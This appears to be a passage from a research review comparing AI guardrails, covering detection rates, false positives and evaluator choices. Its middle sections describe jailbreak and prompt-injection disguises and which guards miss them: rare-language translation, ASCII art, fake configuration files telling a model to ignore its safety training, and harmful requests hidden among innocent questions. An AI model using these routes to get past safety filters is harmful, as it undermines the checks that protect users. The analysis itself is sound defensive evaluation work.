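The table gives results for nine of the systems, sorted by the share of harmful requests they caught. The times are for one request.

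| System | Kind | Requests: caught | Requests: false positives | Answers: caught | Answers: false positives | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Open classifier | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | LLM judge | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| Ministral-3B | LLM judge | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.43 |
| WildGuard | Open classifier | 92.5% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.17 |
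| Lakera Guard, default | Commercial API | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | LLM judge | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.04 |
| OpenAI moderation | Commercial API | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Open classifier | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Commercial API | 52.9% | 1.7% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The leading systems caught 93 to 96% of harmful items, and Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference between the best specialised guards and the best LLM judges. They compared systems in pairs, using only the prompts on which the two disagreed. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 40 harmful requests that gpt-oss-120b missed, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 that Qwen3Guard-8B missed. After correcting for ten such comparisons, they could not rule out chance as the explanation for this difference. Qwen3Guard-8B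 could still be up to about three points better, so the test doesn't prove that the two are equal.

Detection rates vary far more within each kind of guardrail than between the best of each kind. Open classifiers caught between 18% and 95% of the harmful requests, and LLM judges between 62% and 94%. A buyer can therefore infer very little about a product's detection rate from the fact that it is a "specialised guardrail".

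Waibl and colleagues put commercial APIs and open classifiers in the same specialised class, but the commercial products did worse than the class as a whole. Six open classifiers each caught more harmful requests than any of the three APIs, while flagging less than 1% of the harmless ones. However, three products are a small sample, the team couldn't get access to two other commercial guardrails, and the Azure result comes from a single run.

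Much of Azure's low score comes from a mismatch between its four harm categories and the test's eleven. Azure caught 90% of the hate speech, 93% of the sexual requests, 90% of the self-harm requests and 74% of the physical harm requests. But it caught only 7% of the requests about hacking and 13% of those about privacy violations, which its categories don't clearly cover. OpenAI's moderation endpoint was similarly uneven. It caught 95% of the physical harm requests but 38% of those in a category that includes scams and misinformation.

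A buyer may care about only some of these categories. GPT-5.2 scored far higher than Azure overall, but on self-harm Azure scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 67%. With 100 prompts in each category, small gaps could easily be due to chance, but this one is probably too large for that. A company that runs a forum for teenagers could reasonably prefer Azure despite its much lower overall score.

### Speed and cost

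On content moderation, the median specialised system was about five times as fast as the median LLM judge, but only about three times as fast when only hosted systems are compared. Ministral-3B was the only LLM judge that answered in less than half a second.

Cost depends on whether the operator has enough traffic to process requests in large batches. Qwen3Guard-8B cost about 13 cents per 1,000 requests when a rented GPU handled them one at a time, but less than half a cent when a cheaper GPU handled them in large batches. The hosted gpt-oss-120b cost about 6 cents, roughly half the price of the first setup and fifteen times the price of the second.

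Citations of BELLS-O should specify the version, because its findings changed after the conference abstract. In the abstract, Waibl and colleagues covered 28 systems and described specialised guards as 5 to 10 times faster and about 10 times cheaper at content moderation. The latest version adds five systems, reduces the speed advantage to about fivefold and drops the claim of a general cost advantage. It also reports prompt injection separately from jailbreaks, which reveals a strength of dedicated detectors that the abstract did not mention.

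### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Waibl and colleagues compared how well 14 LLM judges and five dedicated detectors catch jailbreaks. They wrapped harmful and harmless requests in 13 techniques, such as role play, encoding and translation into rare languages, and added three other collections of attacks. On the wrapped harmless requests, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the detectors and 14.2% for the judges. Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks, but it also flagged most of the harmless requests.

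The judges had a higher median detection rate than the detectors on three of the four datasets. The exception was a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had posted online, where the median was about 92% for the detectors and 73% for the judges. The detectors' developers may well have trained on similar prompts. That dataset also contributed no harmless prompts, so a detector that flags prompts for their suspicious form could not produce false positives there.

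A less familiar trick was to hide a harmful request among innocent questions and answers. PIGuard and two versions of Prompt Guard caught less than 7% of these prompts, while the median LLM judge caught about 90%. Both kinds of system did poorly when the request was drawn in ASCII art, with letters made of typed symbols. Of the 19 systems, 17 caught less than half of those prompts, and the other two also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless ASCII drawings.

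Newer or larger judges mostly raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch more attacks. GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts, compared with 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but it also caught fewer jailbreaks, 86.4% compared with 90.5%. Raising the flagging threshold would also lower both rates, so these results can't establish whether GPT-5.4 is better at telling harmful from harmless prompts or is just more reluctant to flag.

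Two detectors, Lakera Guard and PIGuard, caught 95.6% and 92.1% of prompt injections, while the best LLM judge caught 69.2%. PIGuard is more impressive because it flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts, compared with Lakera Guard's 14.4%. But nearly all of the detectors' lead comes from one of the two datasets, where no judge caught more than half of the injections. On the other dataset, GPT-5.2 caught 96% and both detectors caught about 99%.

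The first dataset contains many injections that ask for nothing very harmful, but the researchers asked the judges only about harm. A judge that correctly answered "not harmful" to such an injection was therefore marked as having missed it. The comparison is fair for an operator who plans to use the same prompt, but it doesn't show that general models are bad at spotting injections, since a prompt that asked about injection might narrow the gap. The jailbreak and injection results also come from a single run.

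### Comparisons with a vendor involved

Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in June 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops several of the guards compared and so has an interest in the outcome. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it has published every prompt it used, so others can check much of the work.

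Each model classified 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is available only through OpenAI, but Artificial Analysis ran all the other models on the same class of graphics processor and timed them one request at a time. This makes its speed comparison among the open models more controlled than the one in BELLS-O, where hosting companies served some open models and the researchers ran others themselves.

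The policies were less uniform. Some guards used their built-in policy or a template from their developer, while others needed a policy from the evaluator. Artificial Analysis wrote a criterion for IBM's Granite Guardian that lists jailbreak attempts among the things to block, but its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't mention them. If a prompt used a jailbreak technique for a harmless purpose, both guards could follow their instructions and still give opposite verdicts, and one would be scored as wrong against the dataset's label.

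The headline score averages three F1 scores, so it partly reflects the mix of prompts in each dataset, which ranges from about 7% toxic in ToxicChat to 44% unsafe in XSTest. Artificial Analysis also reports missed unsafe prompts and blocked safe prompts separately. It found that some models catch more unsafe prompts but block more safe ones, and concluded that no single guardrail is best for every product. Its comparison includes only two LLM judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which it describes as exploratory baselines.

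Some vendors run the whole comparison themselves. Guardrails AI publishes the AI Guardrails Index, which covers 24 systems, and Waibl and colleagues note that the company's own products lead most categories. White Circle made *CircleGuardBench*, which measures detection, false alarms, resistance to jailbreaks and response time. Waibl and colleagues object that it merges accuracy, speed and resistance into one score, so an operator with a strict time limit can't tell which guard to choose.

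A vendor that runs its own index chooses the test items, the labels and the weights, and has probably trained its product on a similar idea of what counts as harmful. Its product can therefore come out ahead without any dishonesty. The product may also really be the best, particularly on the task it was designed for, but buyers should check the vendor's lead on other data. If a vendor's index ranks a competitor first, that is stronger evidence, because the result goes against the vendor's interest.

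### Studies of many open classifiers

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples. This is more than fifty times the number of requests in BELLS-O, so random error should be much smaller. The samples come from four existing datasets, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which were built to test whether models comply with harmful requests.

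The weakness of *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* is its choice of metric. The abstract calls recall (the detection rate) "the critical metric for safety applications", on the grounds that missed harm is more dangerous than a false alarm. A filter that flags everything has perfect recall. The argument may suit a service where a single miss could be fatal, but most operators can't use a ranking that omits the false-positive rate, however large the test set.

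Hu's *Safety-Flag* merged seven existing benchmarks into one test in which systems either flag an item or don't. Six general models and four dedicated guards judged the same items. Hu also released each system's decision and confidence score for every item, so other researchers can reset the thresholds to a common false-positive rate and compare the systems again without rerunning them.

*TRACE* compared 18 open classifiers and found that those built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally did better than those of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. It attributes the difference to the underlying models' abilities. That is plausible, but the classifiers also differ in age and training data.

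BELLS-O allows a closer comparison because it tests two versions of PolyGuard, one built on Qwen and the other on a Mistral model. The two caught 92.9% and 92.4% on requests, and 94.3% and 94.0% on answers. The base model made almost no difference there, which suggests that training data may explain much of the pattern in *TRACE*. One pair of guards isn't enough to confirm this, especially since *TRACE* also tests written reasoning, which BELLS-O doesn't.

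### Why the studies disagree

The studies held different things equal, which limits what each can explain.

| Study | Kinds compared | Held equal | Left to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues, 2024 audit; Hartmann and colleagues, 2025 audit | Commercial APIs | Texts; in one experiment, everything but the group term | Hidden processing, policy |
| Mariaccia and colleagues | LLM judges, open detectors, one API | Prompts; the question put to the judges | Intended task, policy, threshold |
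| Waibl and colleagues | All three | Items, harness; the judges' prompt | Guard models' formats and policies, threshold, hosting |
| Artificial Analysis | Open classifiers, two LLM judges, one API | Prompts; hardware, except for the API | Formats, policies, threshold |
| Harsh and colleagues | Open classifiers | Samples | Training and built-in policy |
| Hu | LLM judges, dedicated guards | Items; the choice to flag or not | Training and built-in policy |

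The biggest apparent contradiction is between the two BELLS studies. In 2025 the LLM judges beat every specialised system, but in 2026 the best specialised systems matched them on content moderation. This is partly because BELLS, unlike BELLS-O, tested attack detectors on plain harmful requests.

Newer classifiers explain another part of the difference. Qwen3Guard, which did best on requests, came out after BELLS. But newer classifiers can't be the whole explanation, because at least one strong open classifier was already available when Mariaccia and colleagues chose their five systems. WildGuard dates from 2024, and it caught 92.5% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Mariaccia and colleagues warned that their findings applied only to the systems they tested, and the BELLS-O results support that warning. Llama Guard 4 did poorly in both studies.

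Lakera Guard also appears in both studies, but its results are much harder to compare. It caught 66.5% of direct harmful prompts with 10.1% false positives in the first study, and 89.6% with 20.3% false positives in the second. The difference could reflect a change to Lakera's model, different settings used by the researchers, or an easier second set of prompts.

Both studies found that dedicated jailbreak detectors react to the form of an attack and often misjudge its content. This is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because Mariaccia worked on both studies and CeSIA, a French research centre, was behind both.

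The choice of harmless prompts probably explains some of the disagreement about false alarms. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline content from BELLS-O, and most of the systems they tested flagged almost no harmless requests. XSTest, one of the datasets that Artificial Analysis used, consists largely of safe prompts with dangerous-sounding words, which are much harder to classify. A system with a false-positive rate near zero in BELLS-O may therefore still have a higher rate on harmless questions about topics such as crime novels or medication.

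Neither BELLS-O nor the Artificial Analysis study compares the three kinds of guardrail at the same false-positive rate. This matters little when comparing Qwen3Guard-8B with the three commercial APIs on BELLS-O's requests, because Qwen3Guard-8B caught more of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless ones. It matters more when comparing Qwen3Guard-8B with Ministral-3B, which caught slightly more harmful answers but wrongly flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones. Only a comparison at the same false-positive rate could show which of the two is better at recognising harmful answers.

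## How much do the evaluator's own choices change the result?

To test guardrails under uniform conditions, an evaluator has to choose which harms to include, what counts as an attack, how to ask for a verdict, how to read the reply, and where the test items and their labels come from. Most of these choices favour some systems over others, and the effects can be large. After Waibl and colleagues changed the code that reads replies, one guard's detection rate on harmful requests rose by nine points, more than the gap between the first and the fifteenth of their 24 systems.

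### Which harms the test includes

Azure AI Content Safety ranked 23rd of those 24 systems, mainly because its four categories don't clearly cover subjects such as hacking and privacy. On the four test categories that match its own (hate speech, physical harm, sexual content and self-harm), it caught about 87% in its single run. That would rank it 14th, ahead of GPT-5.2 (80%), which beat it by almost 37 points on the full set.

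Both rankings are correct, and a buyer should use the one that matches the harms its own rules cover. The same problem affects OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which scored low on scams and misinformation and caught only 47% of the requests in a category that includes plagiarism and spam.

Even within a category, whether a request is harmful can depend on the operator. Waibl and colleagues kept only requests that they considered unambiguously harmful, but one of these was for advice on how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event, which a dating service could reasonably give.

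Some evaluators take their policy from official documents. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 laws, platform rules and professional guidelines. They had language models write examples that break each rule and safe examples on the same topics. Azure's classifier caught 0.3% of the violations based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and OpenAI's newer moderation endpoint caught 10.5%. IBM's Granite Guardian, an open classifier, caught 87.8% in its 3B version. Kang and colleagues interpret low scores like Azure's as gaps in coverage. These scores are a useful warning for a buyer who expects a content filter to enforce the GDPR, but they are weak evidence about how well Azure's classifier does its intended job.

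Their main table gives F1 scores and detection rates but no false-positive rates, so a high detection rate may only mean that a filter flags too much. The test set has about as many safe examples as unsafe ones, so a filter that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100% and an F1 score of about 67 out of 100. WildGuard caught 90.2% of the GDPR violations, but its F1 score was 66.4, no better than flagging everything. MD-Judge 2, another open classifier, caught fewer (84.9%) but had an F1 score of 81.7, so a reader who compared only detection rates would choose the worse classifier.

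Jing and colleagues used a policy mismatch as a control in their test of agents' permissions. They included Qwen3Guard with its usual content-safety categories, and it let through all 80 permitted actions and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. An unauthorised refund contains no harmful language, so a content filter has little to detect. Qwen3Guard also had the highest detection rate on Waibl and colleagues' harmful requests, so a score under one policy may be very weak evidence of performance under another.

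### What counts as an attack

Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks in Waibl and colleagues' test, the highest rate of 19 systems, but its false-positive rate was 81.9%. That false-positive rate depends on the team's decision to label harmless requests as harmless even when they were disguised the way jailbreaks are.

An evaluator could instead count every disguised request as an attack. The table compares the two definitions on the jailbreaks the team built itself, 5,507 with harmful requests and 899 with harmless ones. The second row is calculated from the same verdicts as the first.

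| What counts as an attack | Lakera Guard: caught | Lakera Guard: false positives | GPT-5.2: caught | GPT-5.2: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only disguised requests that are harmful | 85.7% | 53.6% | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| All disguised requests | 81.2% | no harmless items left | 73.7% | no harmless items left |

Under the first definition, the two systems catch about the same share, and GPT-5.2 has far fewer false positives. Under the second, Lakera Guard catches 7.5 percentage points more, and the evaluator needs a new set of ordinary prompts to measure false positives. Lakera's default policy flagged 20.3% of the plain harmless requests in the content moderation test, so its false-positive rate might be closer to that. But the second row is unfair to GPT-5.2 because it was prompted only to judge whether the text was harmful.

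Neither definition works well for every disguise. One disguise wraps the request in a fake configuration file with instructions for the model to ignore its safety training. Lakera Guard flagged all 100 harmless requests wrapped this way, and even GPT-5.2 flagged 48. Many operators would want such requests flagged. Another disguise is translation into a rare language such as Zulu. Lakera Guard flagged about 20% of the harmless requests translated this way, and these are clearly false alarms, since someone who asks for a recipe in Zulu is not attacking anything. Reporting results for each technique separately lets readers apply their own definition.

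The way an evaluator averages results also changes the score. Lakera's 81.9% false-positive rate is the plain average of its rates on three datasets (53.6%, 95.9% and 96.2%). Pooling all 1,945 harmless prompts would give about 76%. The 836 harmless prompts in the second dataset are all disguised versions of one sentence, so they test many disguises of a single harmless request.

### Turning a reply into a verdict

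A language model returns text, so the test harness needs a rule for converting it into a verdict. Waibl and colleagues call this rule a result mapper. Theirs accepts replies that begin with 0, 1, "safe" or "unsafe", counts provider blocks as flags, and excludes everything else. Some guards return two labels, the first for the user's request and the second for the model's answer. In a test of answers, a mapper that read the first label would record a false alarm whenever a model refused a dangerous request.

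Waibl and colleagues had tested most of the same systems about six months earlier with other mappers and settings, so comparing the two sets of results gives a rough measure of how much these choices matter. ThinkGuard, an open classifier, gained 9.0 points on requests and 9.5 on answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about four on each. They attribute these gains to the mappers, but this wasn't a controlled experiment, and the earlier set of answers also contained 100 extra items. On requests, 17 of 22 systems stayed within two points of their earlier detection rate.

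ShieldGemma-2B lost 6.5 points on requests and 8.6 on answers, which the team attributes to explicitly setting its temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely one. This could lower detection if, for example, a guard gives the label "unsafe" a probability of 30% on each of ten harmful prompts. If it samples labels according to their probabilities, it will flag about three prompts. At temperature 0 it will flag none, because "safe" is always more likely.

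Random sampling would catch more harm here, but the same text could get different verdicts on different runs. If the weights are open, the evaluator can avoid this by reading the probability directly and setting a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 would flag all ten prompts but would also cause more false alarms elsewhere.

Evaluators also need a rule for counting a guard's middle label as safe or unsafe. In strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 95.8% of harmful answers; in loose mode it would have caught 88.8%. For the smallest version, the rates on harmful requests are 92.7% and 80.6%. The 8B model flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in strict mode, but the test set contains no borderline prompts, which are the most likely to be labelled "controversial". An evaluator who uses strict mode should therefore include some, or the comparison will favour Qwen3Guard.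 Yang and colleagues avoid choosing a mode by calculating a grader's results twice when it returns "disputed", once counting the label as safe and once as unsafe.

How an evaluator handles missing verdicts can change a score even more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no readable verdict on about 276 of the 1,400 requests in an average run. It wrote a refusal instead 224 times, ran out of space 46 times and gave an unreadable reply six times. Waibl and colleagues excluded these cases and reported a detection rate of 61.9%. If all 276 requests were harmful, counting them as misses would lower the rate to about 46%, and counting them as flags would raise it to about 71%.

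The right way to count missing verdicts depends on what the application does when the guardrail fails to answer. An application that lets the text through gets the lower rate. One that blocks it gets the higher rate, but also blocks any harmless request that produces no verdict. The 61.9% figure is how often the model is right when it answers, which is useful for comparing classifiers but doesn't describe either application. Waibl and colleagues publish the number of missing verdicts separately and call a system that declines a fifth of its traffic unusable.

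The treatment of missing verdicts also affects comparisons between models. The jailbreak detection rate of gpt-oss-120b was 18.5 points higher than that of gpt-oss-20b when the team excluded written refusals, but only 11.1 points higher when it counted them as blocks. *SafePyramid* also excludes refusals. GPT-5.5 has its best average score, 54.2%, but refused 7.9% of cases, while Kimi-K2.6 scored 52.3% and refused 3.4%. If refusals counted as failures, both would score about 50%.

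Jing and colleagues keep every case in the calculation. An unusable reply blocks the action, but they count it separately from a correct denial. This approach is better for as-deployed tests because it records both whether the action was blocked and why.

### One prompt for all, or a template for each

Waibl and colleagues tried three prompts on four general-purpose models before choosing one prompt for all LLM judges. The first, short prompt asks whether the text is harmful. The second adds instructions about content moderation, and the third also lists the test's 11 harm categories. The table shows the share of the 1,400 requests that each model classified correctly.

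| Model | Short prompt | Longer prompt | Longer prompt with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.2 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 19.4 points with the short prompt. With the second prompt, the lead shrinks to 1.6 points and Mistral Large 3 overtakes gpt-oss-120b. Three of the four models do worse with the full list of categories than with the short prompt, even though the list describes exactly what the test contains.

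The team chose the short prompt because it is cheap to run and doesn't steer models towards the test's categories. Those are reasonable grounds for using one prompt for every model, but its wording can suit some models better than others. A customer who had picked Claude would probably try several prompts and keep the best. An evaluator can imitate this by trying the same small set of prompts on every model and choosing each model's best on separate data before running the test. Waibl and colleagues compared their prompts on the test items, which could favour the models that the chosen prompt suits.

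Jing and colleagues acknowledge that letting specialised guards keep their native templates limits what a comparison can show. The eight guardrails in their study use different templates and reasoning settings, so the researchers compare complete configurations and don't attribute the differences in results to the models. For example, Qwen3.5-27B judged all 160 test cases correctly, while Qwen3.5-9B produced both false positives and false negatives. But only the larger model reasoned before answering, so size may not explain the difference.

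A second experiment varied the prompt the guardrail uses to get a decision, with reasoning switched off for both models. In one comparison, the researchers replaced a direct question with a detailed review in a fixed output schema. Of 80 permitted actions, the number that went through changed by between −3 and +27, depending on the model and run. In five of six runs, some permitted actions started to go through while others stopped. An operator who looked only at the total could miss that a change had broken requests that used to work.

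How much of a policy a model reads at once can matter more than the policy's wording. In *SafePyramid*, each case is a conversation with a policy of 16 to 33 rules on average, and the model must list the rules the conversation breaks. The score is the share of cases in which the model's list matches the reference list, averaged over four levels of tolerance for errors. With the full policy, GPT-5.5 scored 54.2% and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 23.6%. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time, the scores were 55.5% and 52.4%, respectively.

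The gap between the smaller model and GPT-5.5 therefore shrank from 31 points to three. The smaller model can judge most individual rules about as well as GPT-5.5 but struggles to apply many at once. An operator who can afford a separate call for every rule may not need the larger model.

Evaluators also choose how much context to give a guard. Kang and colleagues tested 14 guards on isolated texts and on conversations. For risks in code generation, 12 had higher F1 scores on conversations than on isolated texts, and for cybersecurity, 13 did. The researchers credit the added context, which seems plausible, although the conversations may also have made the harmful intent more explicit. A test of isolated messages could underrate a guard that sees whole conversations when deployed.

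### Test items written by a model

Ministral-3B detected about 97% of 1,100 harmful requests, 380 of which another Mistral model had written. When Waibl and colleagues paraphrased those 380, the overall detection rate fell to about 94%, a loss of about 33 detections. The other requests hadn't changed, so the rate on the 380 must have fallen by roughly nine points. The researchers attribute Ministral-3B's original lead to a generator fingerprint, a regularity in a related model's style.

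To remove the fingerprint, the researchers took about 7,000 human-written prompts with Mistral paraphrases of each, and trained a model from another family to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. They then compared every system's detection rates on the rewritten prompts and on the other 720. Most systems did slightly better on the rewritten ones, by a median of 2.8 points. The Mistral-based systems gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points, so they no longer had a clear advantage.

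The same comparison shows a possible second bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 77.4% of the synthetic prompts but only 57.8% of the others, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 12.2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped build the test by selecting the best candidates from the Mistral model's output, before people made the final choice. Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that it favoured prompts Claude models catch easily. Selection may not fully explain the gaps, because OpenAI's moderation endpoint played no part in building the test and still had a gap of 9.9 points.

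The same check can't be done for the test of answers, because Mistral wrote all the answers and there are no human ones to compare them with. Ministral-3B has the highest detection rate on this test, 96.1%. The paraphrasing may have removed its advantage on answers too, but nobody has measured this.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by using several generators. In *SafePyramid*, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote the policies for one difficulty level. A Claude model did best on GPT's policies, a GPT model on Gemini's and a Gemini model on Claude's. Since no family came first on its own model's policies, the results suggest that any fingerprints had little effect on the ranking.

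### How reliable are the reference labels?

A detection rate is accurate only if the test items are labelled correctly. If 3% of the prompts labelled "harmful" are harmless, a perfect guardrail will score only 97%. An error of that size matters when the best systems are one or two points apart.

Human labels are better documented in some studies than in others. Three annotators with security experience independently labelled Jing and colleagues' 200 permission cases and agreed on 186. Discussing the other 14 changed the majority label in three cases. For another 1,594 requests, the researchers took the answers from the software that enforces the access rules instead of from annotators. This works only when the policy is formal enough for a program to execute. In Waibl and colleagues' test, two of the researchers approved every request, but the team doesn't report how often the two agreed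 at first, and one of them reviewed only 200 of the 1,000 harmful answers.

Models often do most of the labelling in larger sets. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 label 37,660 answers as safe, unsafe or disputed. When all three labels matched, experts checked a random 20% of the answers. When the labels differed, Claude Opus 4.8 also assessed the answer, and experts checked 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the three-way splits.

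This puts human effort where the models are unsure. But all three models can make the same mistake, and no person checked 80% of the labels they agreed on. The researchers also exclude answers with the final label "disputed" from their error rates, which therefore omit many of the answers that were hardest to classify as harmful or harmless. Two encoding techniques account for 365 of the 465 disputed answers.

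Studies that check LLM graders against people give reason for caution. According to Yang and colleagues, *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared graders with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that they became substantially less reliable when the texts were ambiguous and differed in several ways from familiar data. Yang and colleagues also report that *Know Thy Judge* found that the style of an answer can change how often a grader misses harm. Other researchers changed only the grader's prompt, and this changed the reported rate of harmful answers.

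Yang and colleagues audited seven specialised graders and found that none was best at both catching unsafe answers and passing safe ones. All seven caught fewer unsafe answers when the harmful words were hidden in the first characters of successive lines.

Grader errors can hide much of a guardrail's effect. The measured rate of harmful answers is:

measured rate = true rate × grader's detection rate + (1 − true rate) × grader's false-positive rate

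Suppose a grader detects 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 10% of an application's answers are harmful, the grader will flag 12.5% of all answers. A guardrail that cuts the true rate to 2% will lower the flagged rate only to 6.5%. The guardrail has reduced harmful answers by 80%, but the measured reduction is 48%.

An evaluator who has people label a sample of the answers can estimate the grader's two error rates and solve the equation for the true rate. This correction assumes that the grader errs at the same rates with and without the guardrail. That may not hold if the guardrail stops plain requests and lets through disguised ones, which are also harder to grade. The safest approach is to label a sample and correct the rate separately for each type of attack.

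### Which choices to fix, vary or report

An evaluator should fix a condition when one option is clearly better for the question, and vary it when reasonable people would disagree about which option to choose. Some conditions can only be reported, because changing them would mean building a new test or looking inside a vendor's service.

| Choice | Treatment | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Template for specialised guards | Fix | Use the developer's own format |
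| Temperature | Fix | Set it to 0, or read the probabilities and set a threshold |
| Harm categories | Vary | Give results for all categories and for those the service claims to cover |
| Definition of an attack | Vary | Score disguised harmless requests both ways, by technique |
| Strict or loose mode | Vary | Give both, and include borderline prompts |
| Missing verdicts | Vary | Count them as misses and as flags, and state how many there were |
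| Prompt for LLM judges | Vary | Try the same few prompts on every model, using separate data |
| Models that wrote or selected test items | Report | Name them, and show results for human-written items separately |
| Source of the labels | Report | State how many items people checked and how often they agreed |

An evaluator who saves every raw reply can change the categories, the definition of an attack, the mode and the treatment of missing verdicts without running the test again. Only new prompts or temperatures require new runs. Yang and colleagues published the graders' raw outputs along with the verdicts they derived from them, so other researchers can check their interpretation.

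An evaluator can report a ranking without conditions if it holds under every reasonable choice. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode beats Azure both on Waibl and colleagues' full set of harmful requests and on the four categories that Azure was built for (93.5% against about 87%). GPT-5.2 beats Azure only on the full set, so an evaluator who calls it the better filter has to specify the harms.

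## What does a commercial service do to a request around its classifier?

The vendor of a commercial service makes many of the choices that evaluators make themselves when they test an open classifier. The service may clean up a text, detect its language or run extra filters before it returns a verdict. Vendors document some of these steps and let customers change others. Outsiders have to infer the rest from what the service returns.

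### From text to verdict

Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* lists five things that a customer can include in a text request to Azure AI Content Safety: the text, the harm categories to check, any lists of banned terms, whether to halt when a banned term appears, and the scale for the results. Microsoft controls everything else that happens between the text and the result.

Length is the first constraint. Microsoft's *Text Operations* sets a limit of 10,000 characters per request, so a customer with a 45,000-character document has to cut it into at least five pieces and combine five results. If the customer flags the document whenever the service flags any piece, false alarms add up. For k pieces that each have an independent probability p of a false alarm:

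false-positive rate for the whole text = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and five pieces, this comes to 4.9%. The real figure would probably be lower, because pieces of one document tend to trigger the same errors. But a test with short prompts would not detect the effect, and Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that their content moderation prompts are mostly short and direct.

The service may also split texts internally. According to *Azure AI Content Safety*, Microsoft bills text in records of up to 1,000 characters, but the classifier may process text in units of a different size. If a filter reads less of a text than the main model receives, part of the text goes unchecked, so buyers who handle long documents should ask the vendor how the classifier processes them.

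The service may next normalise the text, converting different ways of writing it into one standard form. For example, computers can store an accented letter as one character or as a letter plus an accent, and a service might convert both to the same form. Normalisation can help a classifier trained on only one form, but it can also remove information, as when lower-casing turns "US" into "us". None of Azure's five fields controls this step, so a customer can't compare results with and without it.

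An evaluator's own software can add steps too. *Azure Content Safety*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for its any-guardrail library, describes a function that sends a string to Azure's text analysis. If the string is the path of a file on the user's computer, the function uploads that file for image analysis instead. Evaluators who use such libraries should log the request their machine sends.

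Requests to Azure have no language field either. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* states that the service handles several languages, whereas an older Microsoft product's classifiers supported only English. A service can handle several languages by using one multilingual classifier, using a separate classifier for each language, or translating everything into English. These designs would probably make different mistakes, so a good result in English is weak evidence about other languages. Almost all of Waibl and colleagues' content moderation prompts are in English.

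Customers have more control over categories and thresholds. On Azure, they can leave out any of the four harm categories and replace the four-level severity scale with a finer one that runs from 0 to 7. The finer scale has seven useful cut-offs instead of three, which makes it easier to match another guardrail's false-positive rate.

A single result can combine several filters. Microsoft says it runs text through "an ensemble of classification models", and customers can add their own lists of banned terms. If they set the service to halt when a listed term appears, it skips the harm analysis for that text, and an evaluator who reads only the severity scores will have no data for it.

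Extra filters may also explain some high false-positive rates. Lakera's strict default policy flagged 20.3% of the harmless requests in Waibl and colleagues' test, but each detector may have flagged fewer. By the formula above, seven independent detectors that each flag 3% of harmless texts would together flag 19%. Lakera's optional breakdown by detector would show whether one detector or many caused the false alarms.

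The service or the application then has to turn the results into an action. Amazon's Bedrock can mask personal details, which is hard to score because the service has neither allowed nor blocked the whole text. Suppose an answer contains dangerous instructions and a telephone number, and the service masks only the number. An evaluator who counts any intervention as a detection would record a success, even though the instructions reached the user.

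Finally, the guardrail may not answer in time, and what happens then again depends on the application. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, but 2% of calls time out, regardless of content. An application that lets those requests through will catch 93.1% of the harmful requests and flag 0.98% of the harmless ones. One that blocks them will stop 95.1% of the harmful requests, but also about 3% of the harmless ones. The operator who writes the application usually makes this choice, so a vendor's published accuracy can't include it.

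However, an apparent technical failure can be related to a prompt's content. In Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak tests, an API returned no response to 44 prompts, 42 of which were harmful. The researchers think these were probably safety rejections that their software failed to record.

### LLM judges have hidden layers too

The company that hosts an LLM judge can run its own filters around the model. These filters process every harmful text sent to the judge, and they may block the request even though the customer only wants a label.

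Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three ways a request to a Claude model can fail. A separate classifier can stop the reply, the API can reject the input with an error code, or the model itself can write a refusal. The classifiers are always on. When one stops a reply, the API returns a successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic also lists stopped requests in batch jobs as "succeeded".

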